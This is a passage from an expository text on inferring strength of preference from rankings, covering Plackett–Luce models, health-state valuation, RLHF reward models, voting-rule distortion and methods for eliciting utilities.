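|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 97% |

Larger gaps always make the ranking more probable, so no finite estimate of their sizes is best. Their relative sizes are also unclear, because once two gaps are large, making one ten times as large as the other barely changes the probability. Getting the same ranking 50 more times does not help.

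Her consistency doesn't show that she cares a great deal either. Employer C's two contracts were identical except that one paid €3,000 less. If the difference had been €1, she would still have picked the better-paid contract every time, even though €1 would hardly have mattered to her. Under the model, such consistent choices imply an enormous gap between the contracts.

A researcher can get finite estimates by starting with a prior that makes very large gaps unlikely. But if the answers are perfectly consistent, the size of the estimated gaps depends heavily on that prior, as it did for the Bayesian adviser who had only one ranking.

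### Agreement between people

Researchers usually get their percentages by asking many people once instead of one person many times. If 90 out of 100 people rank A above B, the Plackett–Luce model estimates a gap of 2.20, the same as for one person who chose A 90% of the time. But all 90 may be certain that A is better, and the other ten may be equally certain that B is. In that case, no one has made a mistake, and the 90% measures only how many people hold each view.

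The level of agreement in a group can therefore differ greatly from the strength of its members' preferences. Suppose 100 people choose between two jobs that are identical except that one pays €1 more. All of them take the better-paid job, so the estimated gap is infinite, although none of them would much mind getting the other. The same people then choose between living in Lyon and Paris, and they split 50–50, so the estimated gap is zero. Zero may be a fair average, even though each person may strongly prefer one city.

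The model can recover average gaps if people's utilities vary around a common average, and if the variation has the assumed shape and the same spread for every outcome. Hogan and Salomon (2009) note in *Confronting Potential Pitfalls in Ordinal Approaches to Health-State Valuation* that such models typically assume this equal spread. Even when the assumptions hold, the averages do not reveal any particular person's gaps.

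### Values for health from rankings

Health economists have tested this approach by comparing it with methods that measure strength of preference more directly. They want a value for every state of health, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, so that they can compare treatments that lengthen life with those that improve it. They usually use standard gambles, in which death is one of the possible results, or time trade-offs, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life in worse health. Interviewers often have people rank the states first as a warm-up, but for a long time researchers made little use of those rankings.

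In 2003, Joshua Salomon fitted a rank-ordered logit to warm-up rankings from 3,395 people in Britain. Each person had ranked 13 descriptions of health, along with death and being unconscious. The descriptions covered five areas, including mobility and pain, and the model assumed that the effects of problems in each area add up, so it inferred the gaps from attributes as well as from noise in the rankings. Its values for 42 health states differed from the mean time trade-off answers by 0.067 on average, compared with 0.040 for a model fitted directly to those answers.

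This result depended partly on the time trade-offs. The rankings gave the relative sizes of the gaps, but Salomon set the scale using the average time trade-off answer for the worst state. When he used the position of death in the rankings instead, agreement was much worse, because people had ranked death lower than their time trade-off answers implied. Both models predicted averages well, but individual answers typically differed from the predictions by about 0.5.

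*Using rank data to estimate health state utility models* (McCabe, Brazier and colleagues, 2006) compared rankings with standard gambles in two British surveys. The researchers set the scale using the position of death in the rankings, so they needed no values from other methods.

| Survey | People | States | Average error of the ranking model | Average error of the gamble model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
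| Health Utilities Index Mark 2 | 198 | 51 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| SF-6D | 611 | 249 | 0.088 | 0.074 |

The errors are differences from the average answers to the standard gambles. The gamble models had an advantage because the researchers tested them on the answers used to build them. Even so, the average errors hide some large ones. In the SF-6D survey, the ranking model was off by more than 0.1 for 84 of the 249 states, compared with 52 for the gamble model.

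McCabe and colleagues also tested the assumption that the odds of preferring one state to another don't depend on which other states are in the list. When they removed some of the states, the estimates changed more than the assumption allows, especially when these were near the top or bottom of the rankings. They also point out that there is no reason to expect a straight-line relationship between values from rankings and values from standard gambles. Only the gambles involve risk, so people's attitudes to risk may affect only those answers.

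*Keep it simple* (Craig, van Busschbach and Salomon, 2009) later found similar agreement across several countries, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 between values from rankings and values from time trade-offs. But the rankings systematically implied larger losses from mild health problems. This difference is compatible with a high correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, not whether they are equal.

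In another review, *Modeling Ranking, Time Trade-Off and Visual Analogue Scale Values*, Craig, van Busschbach and Salomon (2009) found that values from rankings differed on average by only 0.028 from ratings on a visual scale, but by 0.12 from time trade-offs. The ratings and the time trade-offs disagreed by a similar amount, so how accurate rankings appear depends partly on which of the other methods one trusts. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a review of survey methods, likewise reports that rankings agree well with standard gambles and time trade-offs, but raises serious statistical concerns about the models' assumptions.

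One of these concerns is how the models handle people who are certain. In *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) studied a survey in which people aged 65 and over said whether various states would be worth living in. Of the 282 who answered every question, 73 considered at least one state worse than death. At least 39 said, in effect, that life is always worth living. In an appendix, they prove that the model can represent such a person only by putting death infinitely far below every living state.

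But people who say this may not find death infinitely bad. Flynn and colleagues point out that they might still accept some risk of death in a standard gamble for the chance of better health, which would show that the gap is finite. Averaging over everyone does not solve the problem, because the model then converts the number of people who hold a view into a measure of how strongly they hold it. When Flynn's team resampled the answers to raise the proportion of people who considered some state worse than death from 10% to 75%, the value of the worst state fell from 0.26 (better than death) to −0.13 (worse than death).

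Their solution is to include length of life as another attribute. People would then compare, for example, a longer life in poor health with a shorter one in good health. Even those who would never choose immediate death could reveal how many years of life they would give up for better health.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models make a similar inference from people's comparisons. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developers use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also assumes the Bradley–Terry model but doesn't need a separate reward model.

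The size of the gaps matters because training can improve some responses at the expense of others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 test examples during DPO. Overall error fell, but 27% of the examples had higher error than at the start. They argue that training makes these trade-offs without information about which examples matter most.

They also prove that no method can always find the best language model from such comparisons alone. For example, two models might give the same responses to all but two prompts. Model 1 answers a medical question better, and model 2 writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but not on how much better it is.

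| Developer | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a health app | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Maker of a writing app | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers would choose the same response in every comparison, so their data would be identical however much they collected. A training method that uses only this data must pick the same model for both, so one developer will get the wrong model. The adviser had the same problem with C and the gamble, where two utility functions gave the same order but led to different decisions. Despite the theorem, comparisons can be enough to choose the right model, for example when one model gives the better response to every prompt.

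The theorem applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If people compared whole models, their answers would still be ordinal, but would show how they trade one prompt off against another, just as the nine jobs showed how the woman traded salary against days at home. Whitfill and Slocum think this usually takes too long, since a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots. They tried it with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. DPO, using the labellers' comparisons for each prompt, favoured the model the labeller preferred overall in 83% of 401 cases. A version that also used the labellers' statements of how much each improvement was worth did so in 90%.

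The proof also assumes that answers contain no noise, so it does not rule out measuring gaps by how often labellers disagree or change their minds. Whitfill and Slocum give separate arguments against that method. In one, they report that labellers' stated values for more than 25,000 comparisons did not follow the curve they say Bradley–Terry implies. This is weak evidence, because the values come from thousands of different pairs of responses, while Bradley–Terry's assumption is about noise in judging the same pair.

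They also observe that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate a percentage. A reward model can partly compensate by combining comparisons between similar responses. But these comparisons come from different labellers and prompts, so the percentages may reflect how widely people agree rather than how much the difference matters.

Their most convincing objection is that people can be equally sure about improvements of very different importance. Suppose one response corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and another corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly every labeller will prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model will give the two corrections about the same value.

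## Combining rankings from several people

A group that must pick one option often collects a ranking from each member. Even accurate rankings may not show which option has the highest total utility, because the total depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

Suppose 100 employees are choosing between three sites for a new office, X, Y and Z. Of these, 51 rank them X, Y, Z and the other 49 rank them Y, X, Z. Adding up their utilities requires a common scale, so let each person's three utilities sum to 1. Here are two of the many possibilities:

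| | Utilities of each of the 51 (X, Y, Z) | Utilities of each of the 49 (X, Y, Z) | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.90, 0 | 25.3 | 61.95 |
| Second case | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 63.05 | 24.7 |

In the first case, the 51 hardly mind whether the office goes to X or Y, while the 49 care a great deal. In the second case, it is the other way round. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule that uses only the rankings must pick the same site each time. If it picks X, Y would have been 2.4 times as good in the first case, and if it picks Y, X would have been 2.6 times as good in the second.

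### Distortion

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in 2006. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

total utility of the best option / total utility of the option the rule picks,

over all the rankings people might submit and all the utilities that fit them. Like maximum regret for one person, it looks at the worst utilities that fit the answers, but it takes a ratio instead of a difference.

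In the office vote, picking X does the most harm if the 49 care only about Y and the 51 find all three sites almost equally good. Y's total utility is then close to 49 + 51/3 = 66 and X's is close to 51/3 = 17, a ratio of 3.9. The worst ratio for picking Y is 4.1. X is therefore the safest single choice, though it could give the group only about a quarter of the utility that Y would.

The plurality rule picks the option with the most first places. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) outlines a short proof that the rule's distortion is at most m² for m options. If n people vote, the winner has at least n/m first places. Each person's utilities for the m options sum to 1, so their favourite is worth at least 1/m to them. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m × 1/m = n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the best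 option has at most m² times the winner's total.

No other rule that picks a single option can do much better. Following a construction in the survey, suppose 80 people choose among ten options. Eight of the options are each the favourite of ten people. The other two, P and Q, are nobody's favourite, but the supporters of four options rank P second and the supporters of the other four rank Q second. Say the rule picks an option whose ten supporters rank P second. Those ten people might value every option at 0.1, and everyone else might value the winner at zero, so its total would be 1. The 40 people who rank Q second might value Q at 0.5 each, which gives Q a total of at least 21. Picking P or Q would be worse, because the winner's total could then be zero.

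With ten options, the best possible distortion is between 21 and 100. Researchers usually report only that it grows with the square of the number of options. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) argues that this can hide important constants, and that exact figures would be more useful for elections with few options.

The distortion of the Borda count has no upper limit. Suppose 99 people rank four options, and X is everyone's second choice. Each of the other three is first for 33 people, third for 33 and last for 33. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X wins with 198 points to 132 for each of the others. But if people get almost no utility from any option except their favourite, X's total utility is close to zero.

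### Choosing at random

A group can improve its worst case by choosing at random. If the employees toss a fair coin between X and Y, the best site's total is at most 1.61 times the expected total, compared with up to 3.9 times if they pick X. This guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss, so they could still end up with the wrong site.

The advantage increases with the number of options. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, reports that Boutilier and others proved in 2015 that the distortion of every randomised rule grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of options, and that Ebadian and others found a rule in 2024 that matches this rate.

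A simpler rule from the 2015 work does nearly as well. Half the time, it picks an option at random, each with equal probability. Otherwise, it gives each option 1 point for every first place, 1/2 for every second place, 1/3 for every third place and so on, and picks an option with probability proportional to its points. In the office vote, this rule would choose Z 26% of the time, although everyone ranks Z last. A rule can therefore have low distortion and still be a poor choice for a particular vote. The employees could at least remove Z before using the rule.

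### When preferences reflect distances

The bounds are much lower if people's preferences reflect distances. Suppose two neighbours want a short walk to a café and disagree about which of two is better, one at the west end of a street and one at the east end, a kilometre away. The neighbour who prefers the west café might live halfway along the street, and the other right next to the east café. They would then walk 1.5 km in total to the west café, but only 0.5 km to the east one. Picking the east café could be just as bad if their homes were the other way round, so no rule that picks one option without using chance can guarantee a total less than three times the minimum. With a coin toss, the expected total is 1 km, twice the minimum.

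For two cafés and any number of people, majority rule achieves the factor of 3. Suppose at least half of n people prefer the west café. Each of them lives at least half a kilometre from the east café, so the total walk to the east café is at least n/2 × 0.5 = n/4 km. Going west adds at most 1 km for each person who prefers the east café, or at most n/2 km altogether. That extra distance is at most twice the total for the east café, so the total for the west café is at most three times the total for the east café.

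The argument compares two options at a time, so it also covers any option that beats each of the others by majority. Sometimes no option does, but in 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that the rankings are always enough to identify an option within a factor of 3 of the best. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) describes Plurality Veto, a later rule with the same guarantee. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite option that still has points, and the option that loses the last point wins.

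| | Each person's utilities sum to 1 | Costs are distances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule picks one option | Grows with m² | 3 |
| Rule may choose at random | Grows with √m | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

The last entry changed quickly in 2026. The best known guarantee was 2.753 until Ye and Fabian Frank each independently reduced it to 2.5. Shah then reached 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the current figure. Shah and Cai's team both credit OpenAI's language models with much of the work on their proofs. Shah verified his own proof, and Cai's team used a computer to check part of theirs.

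Cai and colleagues build on a rule called a stable lottery. The simplest version they recommend picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen to pass a test. In the test, two options are drawn using those probabilities, a challenger adds any third option, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. The lottery passes if the challenger's option wins no more than a third of the time, whichever option it is. For the office vote, the lottery that passes gives X a 53% chance and Y 47%. An older rule, the maximal lottery, uses one draw instead of two and would always pick X. Using two draws gives a large minority more influence and guarantees a factor of 7/3.

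Voting rules do worse when a group cannot return to an option it has rejected. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, consider a hiring committee that must decide after each interview whether to replace its current choice with the new candidate. When preferences are modelled as distances, no rule without randomisation can guarantee a distortion factor below √13, or about 3.6, in this setting.

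Cai and colleagues point out that the group does not need to know anyone's location, because the guarantee holds for every map that fits the rankings. However, everyone's costs must be distances on the same map. In the café example, this means nobody can lose more than the cost of a 1 km walk. If one neighbour uses a wheelchair and finds each metre ten times as hard, the guarantee no longer applies. The factor of 3 is a ratio of costs, so it cannot be compared directly with the ratios of utilities.

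### Adding a few questions about strength

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2021), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, studied the case where the elicitor can also ask people for their utility for particular options. One such question per person is enough to reduce the distortion from the order of m² to the order of m.

One way to do this is to ask each person how much their favourite is worth, credit the answer to that option, and pick the option with the most credit. Nobody values any option more than their favourite, so no option's total utility can exceed the sum of all the answers. The rule divides that sum among at most m options, so the winner gets at least 1/m of it. With one question per person, the rule finds the better site in both cases of the office vote. In the first, X gets 51 × 0.40 = 20.4 and Y gets 49 × 0.90 = 44.1, so Y wins. In the second, X wins by 45.9 to 19.6.

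Asking each person more questions reduces distortion further. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) summarises the other results from 2021: if the number of questions per person grows with log m, the distortion grows only with √m, and if it grows with (log m)², the distortion stays below a constant. In *Every Bit Helps*, Ebadian and Shah achieve a distortion on the order of m to the power 1/λ with a fixed number of questions, λ. Earlier results imply that no better rate is possible when there are at least as many people as options. With 100 options, and ignoring constants, the distortion is 100 for one question, 10 for two and 4.6 for three. These guarantees do not require utilities to sum to 1, whereas rankings alone give no guarantee without some such scaling.

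The choice of which options to ask about also matters. Ebadian and Shah give a method for assigning offices to doctors who have already ranked them. With nine doctors, nine offices and two questions per doctor, the elicitor first asks each doctor how much they value their favourite office. The elicitor then uses the rankings to work out which office each doctor would take if there were three copies of each office and the doctors who reported the highest values chose first, and asks each doctor how much they value that office. The final assignment has at least a sixth of the highest possible total utility.

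*Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) notes that this approach assumes people can state their values accurately if asked about only a few. That is doubtful when utilities must sum to 1, because an employee has to consider Y and Z before saying that X is worth 0.40. People also have a reason to exaggerate. If the 51 in the first case claimed that X was worth 0.90 to them, X would win by 45.9 to 44.1.

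### Whether the totals mean anything

All these results involve adding different people's utilities or costs. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so multiplying one employee's utilities by ten would make them count ten times as much in the total without changing that employee's choices. Shah observes that rankings can't put different people's utilities on a common scale. Standard gambles can't either, because they place each person's options between that person's own best and worst outcomes.

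If nobody can compare utilities between people, 25.3 and 61.95 don't measure anything, and neither does distortion. The same rankings can still come from groups with very different preferences.

However, a rough comparison may be enough to choose a site. In the first case, choosing Y over X lowers utility by 0.05 for each of the 51 and raises it by 0.80 for each of the 49. X has the higher total only if a unit of utility for the 51 counts more than 15 times as much as a unit for the 49. Someone who can rule that out can conclude that Y is better without knowing the exact rate.

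Distortion is a ratio, so it also requires a meaningful zero point for utility. Adding 1 to every utility leaves all the gaps the same, but the totals in the first case become 125.3 and 161.95, and the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.3.

Making each person's utilities sum to 1 fixes both the unit and the zero, but only by convention. Shah argues that it gives every voter equal weight while keeping the relative strength of their preferences. But equal weight may be wrong if one employee would have to move house and another works from home. Another convention sets everyone's best option to 1 and their worst to 0. In the two original cases, this produces the same winners, but the ratios fall to about 1.5.

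The convention can also change the winner. Suppose the 51 hold (0.40, 0.31, 0.29) for X, Y and Z, and the 49 hold (0.30, 0.70, 0). Y then wins by 50.1 to 35.1. If we rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, X wins by 72 to 58.3. The m² and √m bounds therefore apply to one particular scale, but the office rankings fail to identify the best site on either scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, picking X could give the group only about half of the best total.

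### How common the worst cases are

Distortion measures the worst case among all utilities that fit the rankings, and that case may be rare. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour (2026) assumes that people's rankings contain Plackett–Luce noise, so people who are nearly indifferent often rank the option they like less first. The first case of the office vote would then be unlikely. If each of the 51 had only a 62% chance of ranking X above Y, about 19 of them would put Y first, and Y would win by roughly 68 to 32.

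Under this assumption, the distortion of the Borda count depends on how closely rankings follow utilities, but not on the number of options. The same is true of the Copeland rule, which picks the option that beats the most others by majority. Plurality does much worse because it uses only each person's first choice. The guarantees for Borda and Copeland weaken as people answer more consistently, because the rankings then reveal less about which options people value almost equally.

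A rule that does badly in the worst case can also do well on average. Borda's worst case has no limit, but *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites work by Apesteguia and colleagues showing that Borda produces the highest expected total utility among rules that give fixed points for each place. That average, like any result based on a prior, depends on which utilities the researcher considers likely. The worst-case bounds are still valid guarantees, but they don't predict well how much a typical vote will lose.

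### Deciding without utilities

Some people defend voting on rankings without claiming that it maximises utility. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one person's change of mind break a tie. Someone who values equal say in this sense could know that Y has the higher total utility and still think that X should win by 51 votes to 49. They could accept distortion as a measure of the utility lost by using a fair procedure without concluding that the procedure is wrong.

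This defence is harder to extend to three or more options. As Cai and colleagues recall, Condorcet showed in 1785 that every option can lose to some other option by majority, even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Kenneth Arrow and others later proved that no rule can meet several modest requirements at once. A group committed to majorities can still use distortion to choose a rule for the cases that majorities don't settle. It could elect the option that beats all the others when there is one, and use Plurality Veto when there isn't. If costs are distances, the winner's total cost is always at most three times that of the best option.

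Lu and Boutilier judge a choice by the points a voting rule gives it. In the office vote, X has 151 Borda points and Y has 149. When some rankings are incomplete, they pick the option whose largest possible shortfall from the true winner is smallest. Scoring by points avoids comparing people's utilities, but Borda points treat each step down a ranking as equally important for everyone.

A group that rejects total utility as its goal may still need to know the gaps between options. *Optimal Voting* also considers egalitarian welfare, which judges an option by how well the worst-off person does. In the first case, the worst-off employees get 0.10 from X and 0.35 from Y, and in the second these values are reversed. An egalitarian who accepts the common scale would therefore choose Y in the first case and X in the second, but could not tell from the rankings which case applied.

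## Asking about strength after the ranking

Once an adviser has a complete ranking, measuring strength of preference takes fewer questions, because a limit on one offer's utility also limits the utility of the offers above or below it. The adviser can save more questions by asking only about gaps in utility between offers that could change a decision.

### Settling one decision

The woman still has to choose between C for sure and an even chance of A or E. If A has utility 1 and E has utility 0, the choice depends on whether C's utility is above 0.5. The adviser can settle this with one bound query, by asking her which of the two options she prefers. If she says C, its utility is at least 0.5 and she should take it. She ranks B above C, so B's utility is also at least 0.5, and the adviser knows without asking that she should take B over the same gamble.

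In this case, the adviser has simply asked her to make the decision. When the options are more complicated, a question about strength can be easier than the decision itself. Take the two recruiters in the case that the ranking didn't settle, where the first has a slightly higher chance of leaving her with E:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recruiter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
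| Second recruiter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

B and C make no difference, since both recruiters offer the same chance of each. The first recruiter's advantage in expected utility is therefore

0.1 × 1 − 0.11 × u(D),

which is positive if u(D) is below about 0.91. The adviser asks whether she would rather have D for sure or a 90% chance of A with E otherwise. D is her second-to-last choice, so she will probably find this easy. If she takes the gamble, u(D) is at most 0.9 and she should sign with the first recruiter. If she prefers D, the adviser recommends the second. This would be a mistake only if u(D) were between 0.9 and 0.91, and it would cost her at most 0.1 − 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.001.

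The general procedure is:

1. Use the ranking to discard every dominated option.
2. Subtract the expected utility of one remaining option from that of another. Any outcome with the same probability in both drops out.
3. If the result depends on only one unknown utility, find the value at which the options tie and ask a bound query at or near that value.
4. If it depends on several, ask about the one that could change the result most.
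5. Use the answer to narrow the range of that utility and, through the ranking, of others. Stop if one option is now better whatever the remaining unknowns are. Otherwise, ask again.

Step 4 needs a way to score questions. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, provide one for outcomes described by attributes. Their program finds the option with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most, then asks only about utilities that affect the comparison between these two. In the version for lotteries, an outcome's score is

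difference in its probability × width of its utility range / 2,

because a bound query at the middle of the range cuts it in half. With the two recruiters, D scores 0.11 × 1 / 2 = 0.055, while B and C score zero.

They tested the method on simulated customers renting cars described by 26 attributes, with 378 unknown numbers in the utility model. Fewer than 40 questions reduced the smallest maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 on average. A version that used only comparisons between partial descriptions of cars did well for about the first ten questions, then fell behind versions that also used bound queries. This supports asking about order before strength, particularly since people find comparisons easier, but simulated customers don't get tired or confused as real people can.

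One answer to a question may be more useful than the other. Before the adviser asks anything about C and the even gamble, the smallest maximum regret is 0.5. A bound query at 50% reduces it to zero whatever she says. A bound query at 75% reduces it to zero if she prefers C, but only to 0.25 if she prefers the gamble. Wang and Boutilier considered judging each question by its less helpful answer, which would favour the 50% question here. But with several unknown utilities, every question may have an answer that doesn't reduce the maximum regret, so a program using this rule can stop too early. They got much better results by weighting each answer's benefit by its probability. Both rules evaluate questions one at a time, so a program using either can miss two questions that would help only in combination.

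### Measuring the middle offers

An adviser who expects to make many decisions for her may want to know the utilities themselves to within 0.1. Suppose C's true utility is 0.6 and the adviser halves the range with each question, rounding to whole percentages.

| Chance of A in the gamble | She prefers | Range for C's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | C | 0.5 to 1 |
| 75% | The gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
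| 63% | The gamble | 0.5 to 0.63 |
| 56% | C | 0.56 to 0.63 |

Three questions leave a range of about 0.13, so the adviser needs the fourth. Without the ranking, B and D would each take four more, for a total of twelve. But she ranks B above C and D below it, so B must be between 0.56 and 1, and D between 0 and 0.63. Three questions can narrow each of these ranges to less than 0.1, so the total falls to ten.

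The ranking saves more queries when the list is longer. Suppose she has ranked twenty outcomes, with eighteen between the best and the worst. The adviser writes down nine gambles, with chances of the best outcome of 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%. These are already in order, because she will always prefer a higher chance of her best outcome. Merging the gambles into her ranking takes at most 18 + 9 − 1 = 26 bound queries and places every outcome in a range of 0.1. Halving the range for each outcome separately could take 4 × 18 = 72 queries.

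An adviser who doesn't have a ranking yet would not reduce the total number of questions this way, because ranking twenty outcomes takes at least 62 comparisons in the worst case. The advantage is that most of the questions would be plain comparisons instead of gambles.

As with binary insertion, mistakes can go unnoticed. The adviser should add a check, such as asking whether she prefers B to a 50% chance of A. If she prefers the gamble, she has contradicted either her ranking or her answer about C.

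### Other ways to ask

Suppose her four gaps, from the top down, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so B is at 0.9, C at 0.6 and D at 0.2.

To use a **standard gamble** for C, the adviser starts with chances that make the choice easy, such as 95% and 5%, and moves inwards from both ends until she can't choose, which happens at 60%. Repeating this for B and D gives 90% and 20%.

In **ordering the differences**, she ranks improvements instead of offers. The adviser writes four cards, "from B up to A", "from C up to B" and so on, and asks which improvement is greatest, which is next, and so on. She ranks them as D to C, C to B, E to D, B to A. This takes at most five comparisons and no numbers, but narrows the utilities considerably:

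- B is above 0.75, because the gap between A and B is the smallest of four that add up to 1.
- C is above 0.5, because D to C is a greater improvement than C to B, and E to D is a greater improvement than B to A.
- D is below one third, because two other gaps are larger than the gap between D and E.

The **revised Simos procedure** weights attributes by using blank cards to show the gaps in importance between them. Jean Simos devised the original method in 1990, and José Figueira and Bernard Roy revised it in 2002. The person puts cards named for the attributes in order of importance, then inserts blank cards wherever the difference is larger. No blank means a difference of one unit, one blank means two units, and so on. Figueira and Roy added a question about how many times as important the top attribute is as the bottom one.

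Suppose she orders three attributes as city, commute and pay, from least to most important. She puts one blank between commute and pay, and says pay is seven times as important as city. There are three units between city and pay, so each is worth (7 − 1)/3 = 2. The attributes get 1, 3 and 7 points, or weights of 0.09, 0.27 and 0.64.

The same cards can space out job offers. The adviser doesn't need the question about ratios, because E can be 0 and A can be 1 by convention. The person ranking the offers puts no blanks between A and B, two between B and C, three between C and D, and one between D and E. The gaps are then 1, 3, 4 and 2 units out of ten, which gives the utilities above. If she leaves out the blanks because she doesn't understand what they are for, the offers end up equally spaced. Very small gaps are also awkward to show. Making the gap between A and B one hundredth of the whole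 distance would take 96 blanks.

In **MACBETH**, a method by Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick, the person describes in words how much each pair of outcomes differs in attractiveness: very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. A program checks whether any set of numbers fits her answers, then suggests a scale that she can adjust.

For example, she might say that A is moderately better than C, C is strongly better than E, and A is very strongly better than E. In the basic version, the program numbers the categories from 1 to 6. A moderate difference must be at least 3 units and a strong one at least 4, and a difference in a higher category must exceed one in a lower category by at least the number of steps between them. The program uses the shortest scale that meets these conditions, which puts E at 0, C at 4 and A at 7, so C's utility is 4/7, or about 0.57. Her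 answers alone imply only that C is more than halfway from E to A, and the more exact figure depends on using the shortest scale.

**Sliders** are the quickest to use. The screen shows A at 100 and E at 0, and she drags B, C and D to positions between them, keeping them in order. The adviser should explain what the distances mean, because otherwise the numbers are just ratings. For example, putting C at 60 means that the improvement from E to C is one and a half times as great as the improvement from C to A.

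In a **graded comparison**, she chooses the better of two offers and says how much better it is, for example "B is much better than C" or "A is slightly better than B". Unlike MACBETH, this method doesn't require a program to turn the grades into a scale, but an adviser who wants numbers has to decide how far apart the grades are.

| Method | Answers needed for B, C and D | Uses gambles | What the adviser gets |
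|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 3 | Yes | A single figure for each offer |
| Bound queries | About 10 | Yes | A range of 0.1 or less for each offer |
| Ordering neighbouring gaps | Up to 5 | No | Wider ranges |
| Blank cards | 4 | No | Figures, if every blank means the same amount |
| MACBETH | 4 to 10 | No | Figures that partly depend on the program |
| Sliders | 3 | No | Figures, if she judges the distances carefully |

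### What can go wrong with gambles

Hui and Boutilier tested bound queries on people for a PowerPoint toolbar they had designed. The queries covered 18 outcomes, which differed in how helpful the toolbar was, how many icons it had and how much help the user needed. They halved the range for each outcome until it was no wider than 0.1. Thirteen people answered from descriptions and screenshots, taking about 30 minutes each. The questions were often hard to explain because people had to imagine a toolbar that was helpful only some of the time and compare it with one that was always the same. Some of their answers contradicted earlier ones.

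Eight other people tried both options before answering. For each bound query, they did ten highlighting tasks with one kind of toolbar and ten with a mix of the best and worst toolbars in the stated proportions. This took two hours over two sessions, and people got tired. Their average utilities differed significantly from those of the group that only imagined the toolbars, and they generally valued partial or imperfect help more.

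Hui and Boutilier think the hands-on answers are closer to people's real preferences, but acknowledge that the experiment can't establish this. The groups were small, and only one of the 18 outcomes differed significantly when tested by itself. A shorter version, with a training session and five hands-on questions before the imagined ones, took an hour and gave a pattern similar to that of the full hands-on version. Training without the hands-on questions took half an hour but seemed to make people more aware of the toolbar's drawbacks than of its benefits.

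A job-seeker can't try a 70% chance of a job ten times, but the adviser can let her draw a few times from a bag with seven cards marked A and three marked E. She can also visit the offices before valuing the offers.

Even if she understands the chances, her answers to gambles reflect her attitude to risk as well as the strength of her preferences. This is useful for choosing between C and waiting for A, because waiting is also a gamble. If the adviser wants to know how much pay she would give up for a guaranteed move from C to B, her attitude to risk makes the answers misleading, so blank cards or questions about money would be better.

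People can also find certainty especially appealing. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. These two preferences are inconsistent with expected utility theory, under which dividing both chances by the same number doesn't change which option is better.

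The adviser can test the woman for this effect. If she likes C exactly as much as a 60% chance of A, she should like a 50% chance of C as much as a 30% chance of A, with E as the alternative in each gamble. If she clearly prefers the 30% chance of A, a utility of 0.6 for C will not predict her choices between gambles in which nothing is certain.

### Whether to ask for degrees of preference

Describing strength in words avoids the problems with probabilities, but "much better" may not mean twice as much as "slightly better". Zintgraf and colleagues considered an earlier method in which users gave a degree of preference with each comparison, but decided not to add it to their program. They regard human preferences as intrinsically ordinal and thought that putting degrees on a ratio scale carried too high a risk of misstating them, though they didn't test this. Their objection is stronger against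 methods that treat the stated degrees as exact numbers than against ordering the differences, which only requires the user to say which of two improvements is greater.

When labellers compare responses to train a reward model for a language model, they often say whether one is slightly better, better or significantly better than the other. Developers have tried several ways of using these grades, and some set the spacing between them by hand. One approach, used for Meta's Llama 2, requires a gap in reward between the two responses that increases by one unit with each grade, which treats the grades as evenly spaced.

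Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the spacing from the data instead. Their model gives each response a reward and fits thresholds that divide the gap in reward between two responses into grades. For example, labellers might say "slightly better" when the gap is between 0.3 and 1, "better" between 1 and 2.5, and "significantly better" above 2.5. Near a threshold, either grade is likely. The method, known as ordinal regression, uses only the order of the grades and estimates the rewards and thresholds together. It also penalises large thresholds to stop the gaps from growing without limit, as they did for the perfectly consistent ranking.

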